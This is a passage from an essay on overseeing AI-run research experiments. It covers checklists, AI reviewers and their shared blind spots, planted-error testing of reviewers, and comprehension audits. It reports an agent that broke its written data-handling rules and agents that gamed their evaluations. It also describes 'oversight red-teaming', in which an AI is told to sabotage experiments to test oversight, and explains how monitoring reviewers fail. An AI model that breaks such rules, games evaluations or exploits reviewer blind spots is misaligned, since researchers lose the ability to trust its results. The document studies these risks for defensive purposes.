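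Some authors fill in checklists carelessly. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed the checklists of 1,809 main-track papers at EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language technology. In 281 of them (15.5%), authors answered "no" to a general question but "yes" to a follow-up question that applied only if the first answer was "yes". About 45% of the explanations for a "no" were empty or no longer than ten words, although a short explanation can be adequate. The answers may also be of little use to reviewers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that only 34% of NeurIPS reviewers said the checklist had helped them evaluate a submission.

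The most relevant checklist for the flaws discussed here is REFORMS, which 19 researchers from several fields developed by consensus. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, ask authors 32 questions, including how they tuned their models, why their baselines are appropriate and how they kept test data out of preprocessing. The questions are good, but no trial appears to have tested whether answering them reduces errors, and an author who mistakenly believes that the test data was kept separate will report that it was. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, object that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution", and they see the same weakness in REFORMS.

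There is even less evidence in machine learning about plans fixed before an experiment starts. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes preregistration, in which researchers publicly register their hypotheses, design and analysis before they start, and report any departures. In a stricter form, the registered report, a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the result whatever it is. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) credits registered reports with increasing the publication of null results in psychology. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) pointed out that editors could reduce the bias against null results without preregistration, by hiding results from reviewers.

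Preregistration has been rare in machine learning. According to *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), no NLP journal was known to offer registered reports, though *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) names a journal on recommender systems that allows preregistration. There seems to be no comparison of error rates with and without preregistration.

### Rules that can stop a run

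Written rules do not help if the agent ignores them. In Meiklejohn's song project, the agent broke all the rules on how to split the data, which recordings to reserve and how to set the boundaries within songs. Meiklejohn writes that "every named boundary could be crossed without stopping the run."

In *Science at LLM Speed*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes having a doctorate in computer systems and knowing what held-out data are for, so lack of expertise does not explain why Meiklejohn worked from the AI agent's reports. Meiklejohn did so because an autonomous researcher saves little effort if someone has to reconstruct every run by hand.

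Meiklejohn concludes that the research program must enforce the rules. It should refuse any split that puts one performance on both sides, and deny access to reserved recordings until someone records their release. Every generated file should carry a record of its sources, so that leftovers from abandoned work cannot enter a new analysis. A run should stop if its code contradicts the written method. The program can enforce the first rule by comparing identifiers and the second with a file permission. The last is harder because the program must work out what the written method implies for the code.

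Bainbridge preferred automatic checks on the effects of operators' actions, except where operators must follow a fixed sequence. Such checks don't require assumptions about the operators' strategy. A record of which files a run opened is a check of this kind. It works whether the agent misunderstood the rule, forgot it or never read it.

Keita and Homan apply a similar idea to the number of runs. Their software, K-Veritas, sends an outside service a record of every run, including those that fail or stop early. They designed it mainly to expose fabricated results, but it would also show when an honestly reported score was the best of, say, 40 runs. It cannot record runs made outside the software.

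An automated check can pass for the wrong reason. In the song project, one check compared a recorded value with one recalculated from stored data. The two matched, but both came from the same contaminated computation. Before calling a check independent, Meiklejohn now asks what new information it adds, what unfavourable result it could produce, and which claim that result would rule out.

Meiklejohn's rebuilt system fixes the plan and the program version before it opens sealed data, and permanently records each opening. The account does not compare how many errors the old and new systems let through, but it does include some evidence from fresh data. During a concert on 13 August 2026, the program named 10 of 12 songs correctly at least once. The recording could not have leaked into development because the concert had not yet happened. The program also missed songs and switched guesses at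 the wrong time, and Meiklejohn does not treat the result as an overall accuracy score.

### What procedures leave to people

Bainbridge doubted that procedures could replace knowledge. She argued that instructions cannot cover every possibility, so operators have to "fill in the gaps". She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Filling the gaps requires knowledge that comes from practice, so reviewers who no longer run experiments would have little to guide them when something went wrong that their rules didn't cover.

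In the overnight autoresearch experiments, a linter altered a learning rate, and few procedures would have told a reviewer to look for that. Anyone who has heard of the case can now require programs to print their settings as they run. Procedures improve in this way, but only after someone understands the first case. Bainbridge thought training could help with unknown faults if it taught general strategies instead of specific responses. One such strategy for research is to ask what score the experiment would produce if the method did nothing.

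The best argument for procedures is that most errors are familiar ones, such as leakage, weak baselines and lucky seeds, and people miss them anyway. A program applies the same check to the three-hundredth experiment of the day as to the first. A laboratory's best expert can write the check once, and less experienced colleagues can use it for years. To be worth having, the check only has to do better than the person who would otherwise review the experiment, who often finds fewer than half of the flaws.

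Bainbridge partly accepted this argument. She thought that monitoring for rare faults had to be automatic because people cannot keep watching for them, but she asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. A laboratory can test for this by occasionally running each check on a script with a deliberate leak and confirming that the check still catches it.

The reviewer must still make some decisions that no check in the sequence can settle. In the lesion example, the reviewer had to decide that the data should be split by lesion. If the classifier is meant for new patients, the split should have been by patient instead, and every later score may be too high.

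Accuracy may also be the wrong metric. A classifier that makes 160 errors on 1,000 lesions scores 84% whether it misses 40 cancers and raises 120 false alarms or misses 120 and raises 40, but the difference matters a great deal to patients. Half of the test lesions were malignant, a much larger share than a clinic would see. If hospitals already use a better classifier than the baseline, a perfectly tuned baseline makes the comparison fair but doesn't show whether the new classifier improves on what hospitals have.

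REFORMS asks authors to justify the baseline and the metric, but someone still has to judge the justification. Meiklejohn's project, described in *The Machine in the Lab*, ran into the same limit when every check in its review system passed even though the interpretation of the audio was wrong.

Experts can make many of these decisions before the agent starts, once per project instead of once per run. This saves them a lot of time, but they still need the same knowledge. To reject a baseline, they must know which methods other researchers use and roughly how well those methods score. Bainbridge's concern about practice then applies mainly to the few people who write and revise the procedures. If they stop running experiments themselves, they will be less able to recognise new errors that need a rule, although their existing rules will still catch the old ones.

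## AI reviewers as the checkers

If AI finds flaws better than people do, it matters much less that people are losing the skill to find them. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) makes this case for software. He argues that people approve agent-written code because it looks right and passes its tests, so their approval gives no real assurance, while the queue of unreviewed changes grows with the agents' output. He proposes that a second, independent agent do the review instead, and that people step in only when agents report uncertainty or when a change is risky, unusual or subject to legal rules.

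The low detection rates of human reviewers support the first half of this argument. The second half needs evidence that AI reviewers do better, but Monperrus presents no new measurements. The benchmark he mainly relies on measures how often agents fix a bug that somebody has already reported, whereas a reviewer has to notice the bug first.

### How many flaws AI reviewers find

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had eleven AI systems review them. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper. The worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. In the medical trials, human reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

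The two sets of errors are not equally hard to find, however. The models found the first errors Litvak planted too easily, so he made subtler ones, often by deleting text. He also did not count false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right. Another AI model decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak spot-checked only a few of its decisions.

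In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 180 errors in 15 machine learning papers. The errors were in citations, numbers, mathematics and general consistency, such as a method that contradicts the results. They gave the coding agent Claude Code either a one-sentence request for a referee report or nearly 6,000 words of instructions.

| Instructions to Claude Code | Errors caught | Flags on unaltered papers judged false |
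|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 34.4% | 7.4% |
| 471 words | 66.7% | 12.0% |
| Nearly 6,000 words | 73.3% | 6.8% |

The 471-word version, which mainly listed the four kinds of error with a short example of each, accounts for most of the gain. On a similar set of astrophysics papers, the agent with the longest instructions wrote and ran 21 scripts to check calculations. With the one-sentence request it wrote none, although it had the same tools. An inexperienced reviewer could use such instructions, but whoever writes them has to know which errors to list.

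This benchmark excluded missing controls and inadequate experiments, which cover many of the flaws that make an AI-run experiment wrong. *Tampered ML* comes closer to testing for these. Each item pairs the design of a published experiment with a copy that has one added flaw, and a model has to pick the sounder design. Anthropic's Opus 5 picked correctly in both presentation orders for 77.9% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

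A reviewer usually sees only one design, without a sound original to compare it with. When Opus 5 scored the designs separately, it scored the original above the flawed version in only 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the shortfall comes from the test itself, because the team had removed many easy pairs and human validation suggests that about 14% of the items are not valid. But models often noticed the flaw and excused it. One model preferred a design with a leak because it thought disclosing the leak was better than leaving the procedure unspecified.

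The most careful comparison of AI and human reviewers is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI models.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
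|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. They were limited to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged about nine, so the AI reviewers may have scored better by leaving out minor points. The study measured the quality of the criticisms but not the share of each paper's flaws that a reviewer found.

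The AI reviewers' most distinctive strength was reading the code submitted with a paper, where they found bugs and leakage that the text did not reveal. One scientist admitted that they don't regularly read submitted code because it takes too long.

Anthropic has an AI reviewer read proposed changes to its code before they merge. In a retrospective test, the company estimated that this reviewer would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The checks in use at the time had missed all of these bugs, so stopping a third of them would be a substantial improvement. But the estimate covers only product bugs that caused incidents, not silent ones, and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

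Newer models have replaced most of those in these tests, so current systems probably do better. Even on this evidence, an AI reviewer is likely to catch more errors in a paper's text, numbers and code than a typical human reviewer does. The evidence is weaker that AI reviewers are better than humans at judging whether an experiment can support its conclusion.

### What additional AI reviewers add

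Monperrus concedes that an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code. He proposes running several agents, perhaps based on different models, and requiring all of them to approve. How well this works depends on whether the agents miss the same flaws.

Suppose each reviewer catches 40% of flaws and misses 60%. If three reviewers' misses are independent, together they miss 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. If all three miss the same flaws, together they still miss 60%. The middle column below shows a mixed case, in which all three reviewers always miss the same fifth of the flaws and each has an independent 50% chance of catching any of the others.

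| Number of reviewers | Missed if independent | Missed with a shared blind spot | Missed if identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 30% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 20.1% | 60% |

The three cases look the same with one reviewer, so a laboratory that knows only each reviewer's detection rate cannot tell how much a second reviewer would add.

Litvak's results resemble the mixed case. Seven in 100 errors escaped all eleven systems. If the systems had missed errors independently, multiplying their miss rates suggests that only about one in 6,500 would have. Running the same model three times found nothing new, as expected from nearly identical reviewers. But the commercial tool Refine.ink, which caught only 57 errors by itself, found the most errors that no other system caught.

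A reviewer shares the most blind spots with the author when both are the same model. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models converted programs from Python 2 to Python 3, which handle division differently, and then checked whether the programs still behaved the same. Several models described the difference correctly but then approved code whose behavior had changed because of it.

Adding a review by a different model may catch more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models.

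Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent evidence a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent judges.

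*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt or the training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Both studies concern votes on a single answer, whereas a search for flaws needs only one reviewer to find the flaw. Still, they suggest that unanimous approval by AI reviewers is weaker evidence than it appears.

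AI reviewers that work by different methods seem to catch fewer of the same errors. In the astrophysics test by Zubeldia and colleagues, one system had to open every cited paper it checked, while Claude Code relied more on its own scripts. Both were among the best systems, but whether one caught a given citation or numerical error was almost unrelated to whether the other did.

Ordinary programs and AI reviewers can also each catch errors that the other misses. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested a program that traces each number in a report to its source. It flagged all 49 reports that did not match their own records. It flagged none of 25 reports whose wrong result also appeared in the results file and the log, but an AI auditor flagged 23 of those.

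### Who judges false alarms and omissions

More readings also produce more false alarms. In another test, Dong had an AI auditor read short programs that had passed their visible tests. One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs. Eight readings caught 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Twenty readings by models from three families caught 48.2% and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones.

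Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 such programs, of which 100 are faulty. The eight readings would flag 30 faulty programs and 144 correct ones. The twenty readings would flag 48 faulty and 324 correct ones, so about seven flags in eight would be wrong. Someone would have to sort the flags, and Bainbridge warned of the same problem in control rooms, where too many flashing red lights "will confuse rather than help".

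Some false alarms are easy to dismiss. Kim and colleagues describe an AI reviewer that criticised an air-pollution study for not correcting a known bias, although the manuscript contained an equation that corrected it. Any reader or second AI model that checked that passage could reject the criticism.

Some of an AI reviewer's mistakes are hard to spot without knowledge of the field. An AI reviewer of a particle physics paper complained that outsiders could not reproduce the analysis from the published details. A physicist agreed that the details were missing, but said that the experiment's team keeps them at CERN and nobody expects them to be published. Scientists mentioned ignorance of a field's norms more often than any other weakness. A researcher who no longer works closely with experiments may be unable to tell such a complaint from a serious one.

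An apparent false alarm may also be correct. Dong read the AI auditor's flags on reports and data that were meant to be error-free, and found that some described real faults accidentally introduced during preparation. A reviewer who dismissed unexpected flags as noise would miss these faults.

Omissions are harder to catch because there is no faulty passage to flag. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were deletions. One of them removed a paper's preregistration details and its statement that the team had reported all measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the team reported only the measures that worked.

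A checklist can catch an omission that somebody anticipated, such as an unstated number of seeds. To catch other omissions, a reviewer needs to know what a sound experiment of that kind would contain. Reviewers face the same difficulty when nobody has specified what the code should do. Models from the first three families missed 57 of Dong's faulty programs on every reading. Two AI raters later judged that in 44 of these cases the written specification did not settle the correct answer. An AI reviewer could ask what the program's author intended, but a person has to decide what the program should do.

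AI reviewers also give people little help with deciding which true criticisms matter most, as in the shadow evaluations.

### Who notices when the AI reviewer fails

Bainbridge asked of automatic alarms "who notices when the alarm system is not working properly", and the same question applies to AI reviewers. She suggested "even alarms on alarms" for rare events that people must notice quickly, but a second alarm can fail too.

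The obvious way to check an AI reviewer is to have a second AI model look for disagreements with it. This can expose errors that only one of them makes. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if models share an error and apply it consistently, there is no contradiction to find.

In an engineering post, Anthropic describes a bug in Claude Code that passed several human and automated reviews, automated tests and use by its own staff. On 26 March 2026, the company changed the product to delete Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The bug made it delete the reasoning at every later turn as well, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic reports that finding the cause took over a week.

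Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, notes that this bug and two others justified two months of user complaints about worse results. Anthropic reran its AI reviewer on the faulty change only after it knew that something was wrong. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the related code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not, so a better reviewer could have prevented the problem.

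Experiments have no users to complain about errors, but spot checks by a few experts could reveal them instead. A human expert should share fewer of an AI reviewer's errors than another AI model would. Kim and colleagues compared individual criticisms from different reviewers and found that about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 5% of pairs from a human and an AI reviewer. The experts would have to sample work that the AI reviewer had approved. They cannot learn what it overlooks if they see only the items it ranks as most suspicious, like the staff who read Anthropic's 50 highest-priority transcripts each week.

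Existing spot checks of AI reviewers are small. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) used AI auditors to look for agents that had gamed their evaluations. People inspected 15 audit reports on runs known to contain gaming and 15 on runs the auditor had passed, and agreed with the auditor every time. But if the auditor were wrong about 18% of the runs it passed, a sample of 15 would still have a 5% chance of containing no errors. Reading an audit report is also a weaker check than examining the run, because the report omits anything the auditor failed to notice.

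Experts also disagree with each other. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two scientists who judged the same criticism agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was. If one expert objects to an experiment that the AI reviewer approved, the objection is therefore worth investigating but doesn't prove that the reviewer failed.

Suppose an update leaves an AI reviewer unable to recognise one kind of leakage, which affects 2% of experiments. An expert who checks 20 approved experiments a week will see an affected one about every two and a half weeks. If the expert recognises the leakage 40% of the time, they will take about six weeks on average to discover it. By then, an agent that completes 2,000 experiments a week will have produced about 240 leaky ones. If the expert recognises the leakage only 10% of the time, perhaps through lack of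 practice, they will take about six months to discover it.

Expert spot checks can reveal that an AI reviewer often misses a common flaw, but they are too slow to protect each result, and they work only while the experts keep their skill. Having experts check every result would remove the delay, but also the benefit of automation. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. A laboratory can get more from the same number of expert hours by focusing them on results that other experiments will build on, as long as it still checks some of the rest at random.

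## Testing the reviewers with planted errors and oral examinations

A laboratory rarely knows how often its experts recognise a given kind of flaw. It can find out through error injection, which means planting known errors in work before experts review it.

The laboratory first chooses realistic flaws, ideally from its own past mistakes. Someone who will not review the work then plants each flaw in a copy of a finished experiment. To plant leakage, for example, they could move feature selection from inside the cross-validation loop to before it. They must then rerun the experiment so that the scores and logs match the altered code. Otherwise a reviewer could spot the planted error from a mismatch that a natural error would not cause.

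The reviewers receive these copies among their ordinary work. The laboratory records whether they reject each one and whether they name the right fault, since a reviewer may reject an experiment over a badly labelled plot and still miss the planted leak. After the decision, the laboratory removes every planted flaw, including those the reviewer missed, and checks them off a list. It then shows the reviewer the flaw and the evidence that would have exposed it.

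### Estimating how many flaws remain

Planted errors can also help estimate the number of natural ones. Rome Air Development Center's *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits this idea to H. D. Mills. The idea comes from wildlife research, in which biologists release marked fish into a lake and later count how many fish in a new catch are marked.

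Suppose a laboratory plants S errors, and reviewers find s of them along with n natural errors. Let N be the unknown total of natural errors. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, reviewers should find about the same share of each:

n / N ≈ s / S, which gives N ≈ nS / s.

If reviewers find eight of 20 planted errors and six natural ones, the estimated total of natural errors is 6 × 20 / 8 = 15, which leaves an estimated nine undetected.

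Twenty planted errors are too few for a precise estimate. Finding eight of the 20 gives a detection rate of 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%. At those two rates, finding six natural errors would imply a total of about 27 or 10, so anywhere from four to 21 could remain. That range is still too narrow because it ignores chance variation in the number of natural errors found. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate correct limits. If reviewers find none of the planted errors, the formula divides by zero. The Air Force report also evaluates a modified formula that avoids this and estimates a total of 14 natural errors instead of 15 in the example.

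A larger problem arises when planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. Suppose reviewers find 40% of the planted errors but only 15% of the natural ones. The six natural errors they found would then come from a total of 40, leaving 34 undiscovered instead of the estimated nine. Rome Air Development Center explains that reviewers are then in effect sampling only the easier errors, so the estimate covers only those. This problem is likely in machine learning because people can plant only flaws they already know about. Nobody could have planted an error like the DeepSpeed fault before it was discovered.

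Separate estimates for easy and hard errors help a little. Suppose the reviewers found seven of ten easy planted errors and one of ten hard ones, and that four of the six natural errors they found were easy and two were hard. The estimate is then 4 × 10 / 7 + 2 × 10 / 1, or about 26 natural errors instead of 15. But about 20 of those 26 depend on the one hard planted error that the reviewers found.

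A variant that the report credits to M. Hyman needs no planted errors. Two people check the same work independently, and the errors the first person finds take the place of the planted ones. In the report's example, a program has 100 errors. The first person finds 20 and the second finds 25, including six that the first also found, so the estimate is 25 × 20 / 6, or about 83. With five shared errors it would be 100, and with four it would be 125. A laboratory using this method would have no fake results to clean up afterwards. However, if both reviewers notice the obvious flaws, their finds will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. AI reviewers, which often share blind spots, would have the same problem.

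### Hits, false alarms and the reviewer's threshold

A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. Psychologists use signal detection theory to tell good judgement from a readiness to object. Flagging a flawed item is a hit, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer separates flawed from sound work. The response threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence the reviewer needs before objecting.

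If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F), and threshold = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a sensitivity of zero. These invented reviewers show why both rates matter.

| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about objecting | 40% | 5% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
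| Objects more readily | 70% | 19% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Better at telling them apart | 70% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

The second reviewer catches far more flaws than the first but is no better at telling flawed work from sound work. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, the programmers who judged AI-written assertions had a sensitivity of only about 0.6.

A laboratory that plants errors therefore also needs some work it knows is sound. Such work is harder to obtain, because a reviewer's objection to an ordinary experiment may be correct. The best candidates are experiments that several experts have checked thoroughly, and these are scarce.

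### Why people miss rare flaws

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated baggage search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when they cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in their ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. The specialists knew what the cancers looked like, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference between the two figures, though it may explain some of the 12%.

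The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-screening game found 92% of forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often sees weak baselines might keep catching them but miss a kind of leakage that turns up once a year.

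*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller.

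Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people's minds wander more often when they expect to find nothing. On either account, a reviewer can miss a larger share of serious errors without losing any skill, because agents make fewer of them. That would be another irony of the kind Bainbridge described. But in all these studies people looked at pictures, usually for a few seconds. Reviewing a machine learning experiment takes longer and requires more reasoning, so the effect on reviewers could be smaller.

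### What planted targets change

Airports have used planted targets for more than 25 years. In 2000 the US Federal Aviation Administration announced Threat Image Projection (TIP), which inserts fictional images of guns and other weapons into the X-ray images that screeners inspect. Officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). Many countries now require such a system. When a screener catches a fictional threat, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. US screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

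TIP also shows when screeners' performance declines. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study of TIP records in which the detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes when screeners had a high workload, and then fell faster. The European Union limits each session of X-ray screening to 20 minutes, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. Real weapons are so rare that airports could hardly study such changes without planted threats. An AI laboratory could plant errors to find out whether its reviewers miss more of them in their sixth review of the day than in their first.

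It is less clear whether planted targets make people better at finding real ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only one improved the detection of rare targets. In that one, the researchers inserted short bursts of trials with frequent targets and told people whether they had been right. False alarms also rose. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a later test with newly trained airport screeners. A set of bags with many banned items improved detection, and the gain carried over to the next set, in which such items were rare again. Chen and Howe point out that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants also seemed more careful after a visible failure,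 but only briefly.

Chen and Howe tried a steady supply of planted targets instead. In Australian breast screening, two radiologists read each image and a third settles disagreements. They simulated this with volunteers who looked for a faint letter T, which appeared in 4% of images. They compared it with a system in which only one person did the first reading of each image and used the time saved to read extra images that always contained a T. This raised the share of images with a target to 44%. They told the volunteers about the extra images and gave feedback only on those.

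The volunteers then took an average of 22.8 seconds, instead of 13.5, to decide that an image had no target. Hits increased, but false alarms probably did too, and the evidence for better sensitivity was weak. A second experiment with more realistic tumour shapes gave a similar result, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The comparison was demanding because a single reader with planted targets had to beat two independent readers. The groups were also small, with 13 or 14 first readers in each condition. People became more willing to report a target even though they knew about the plants, so a laboratory may not need to keep its programme secret.

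### Knowledge or alertness

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planting one kind of target helps people find other kinds of target. Students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and the researchers scattered 50 planted targets among these displays. When every planted target was a T, students found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. The more often the researchers planted a letter, the more real examples of it students found.

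In another experiment, the team tracked students' eyes. Planted targets raised the detection rate from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. Students looked at about 17 of the 24 letters before giving up, with or without planted targets, but planting made them look earlier at letters resembling the target the team had planted most often. If reviewers behave the same way, planted leakage would make them check the data split sooner, and they might check the baseline later or not at all.

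Training with failures has similarly narrow effects. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the system miss faults, while others only heard that it might fail. Those who had seen misses relied less on the alarms and overlooked fewer faults when no alarm sounded, but they were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. A human reviewer who has seen an AI reviewer miss a leak may likewise start looking for leaks but still accept the AI's mistaken explanation of an odd score.

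This evidence suggests that planting errors mainly restores alertness to the kinds of error planted. It is weak evidence about whether it also improves knowledge, because the students already knew what a T looked like. A reviewer who has forgotten why feature selection must happen inside the cross-validation loop can learn a little from a planted leak followed by a clear explanation, which is feedback that ordinary approvals lack. Planted errors still give no practice in building an experiment, and Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate unknown faults.

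A laboratory could measure whether its reviewers are learning to find flaws in general. It would plant one kind of flaw at the start and end of the year, without giving feedback, and leave it out of the programme in between. If reviewers get better at finding the familiar kinds but not this one, the programme has taught them to look for the kinds of flaw it regularly plants.

### A programme for a machine learning team

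If 12 researchers each review ten AI-run experiments a week, planting flaws in 5% of the reviews requires six flaws a week, or 78 in a 13-week quarter. If each flaw takes three hours to prepare, one hour to review and half an hour to discuss, the programme would take about 350 hours a quarter, or 6% of the team's working time, plus the computation for the reruns. Agents could do much of the preparation, though a person would have to confirm that each flaw worked as intended.

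In return, the laboratory would know the team's detection rate to within about 11 percentage points. It would know each person's rate much less precisely, because each would see only six or seven planted flaws. If someone found three of seven, the 95% interval for their true rate would run from about 16% to 75%. One quarter's results are therefore too imprecise to rank reviewers fairly, and a monthly standard for each reviewer, like the one for airport screeners, would mostly penalize people for bad luck.

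The most serious risk is that a planted flaw contaminates real research. An inflated score could end up in a slide or a logbook that other agents read before planning their own experiments. Deleting the original file would not be enough, as the leftover files in Meiklejohn's song project showed. The safest approach is to keep planted experiments in a separate copy of the project and block other work from using their results until the review is over. A second person should then check that every flaw on the list is gone.

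Reviewers may also resent the tests, especially if managers use the results against them. Some might waste an afternoon on a suspicious result and then discover that a colleague had invented it. The laboratory can reduce this resentment by announcing the programme, revealing each flaw soon after the decision and reporting only team results. It could also plant flaws for managers who approve experiments, so that junior staff are not the only ones tested.

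Reviewers can also learn to recognise signs that a flaw was planted instead of the flaw itself. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some fictional threats look artificial, which could make TIP less effective. In a code project, the sign might be an odd file date or a change in an unusual style. The laboratory should therefore have different people plant the flaws and should regularly change the mix of flaws. Reviewers who expect planted flaws may also assume that a real error is a test and pass over it, so they should report every flaw in the same way.

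Caruso and colleagues found that rare targets raised people's thresholds for reporting a target even more when people were told after every trial whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that there had been no target. A laboratory would do better to give reviewers feedback on planted flaws than to tell them they were right each time they approve a sound experiment.

No AI laboratory appears to have published results from such a programme for its human reviewers. OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs for its 2024 study of AI critics, but that was a research experiment, not a routine test of staff. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes the closest proposal, "oversight red-teaming" by Chan and colleagues. A company would direct an AI system to subvert research, for example by sabotaging experiments, and see whether the company's oversight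 caught the attempt. The proposal mainly concerns automated oversight and deliberate sabotage, whereas a programme for human reviewers would plant the honest mistakes that agents commonly make.

### Oral examinations for research teams

People can also stop understanding work that contains no error, and planted errors would not reveal this. Lin and colleagues argue that human oversight becomes empty below a minimum level of understanding. They propose that organisations regularly test people without AI help to check whether they are above that level. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield turn this idea into a procedure for AI laboratories. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and the people responsible must explain it.

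The auditors study the work without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, so nobody has time to learn what they should already know. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Team members may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. They can divide the questions among themselves, as long as at least one person understands each important aspect of the work.

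| Aspect of the work | Understanding required |
|---|---|
| Design, behaviour of the code, research process | Thorough |
| Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity |
| Model internals and root causes of model behaviour | No more than the field generally has |

The third row is a response to the objection that nobody fully understands modern AI models. An engineer must know which data a network learned from and why the team chose that data, but doesn't have to explain why the network learned a particular thing.

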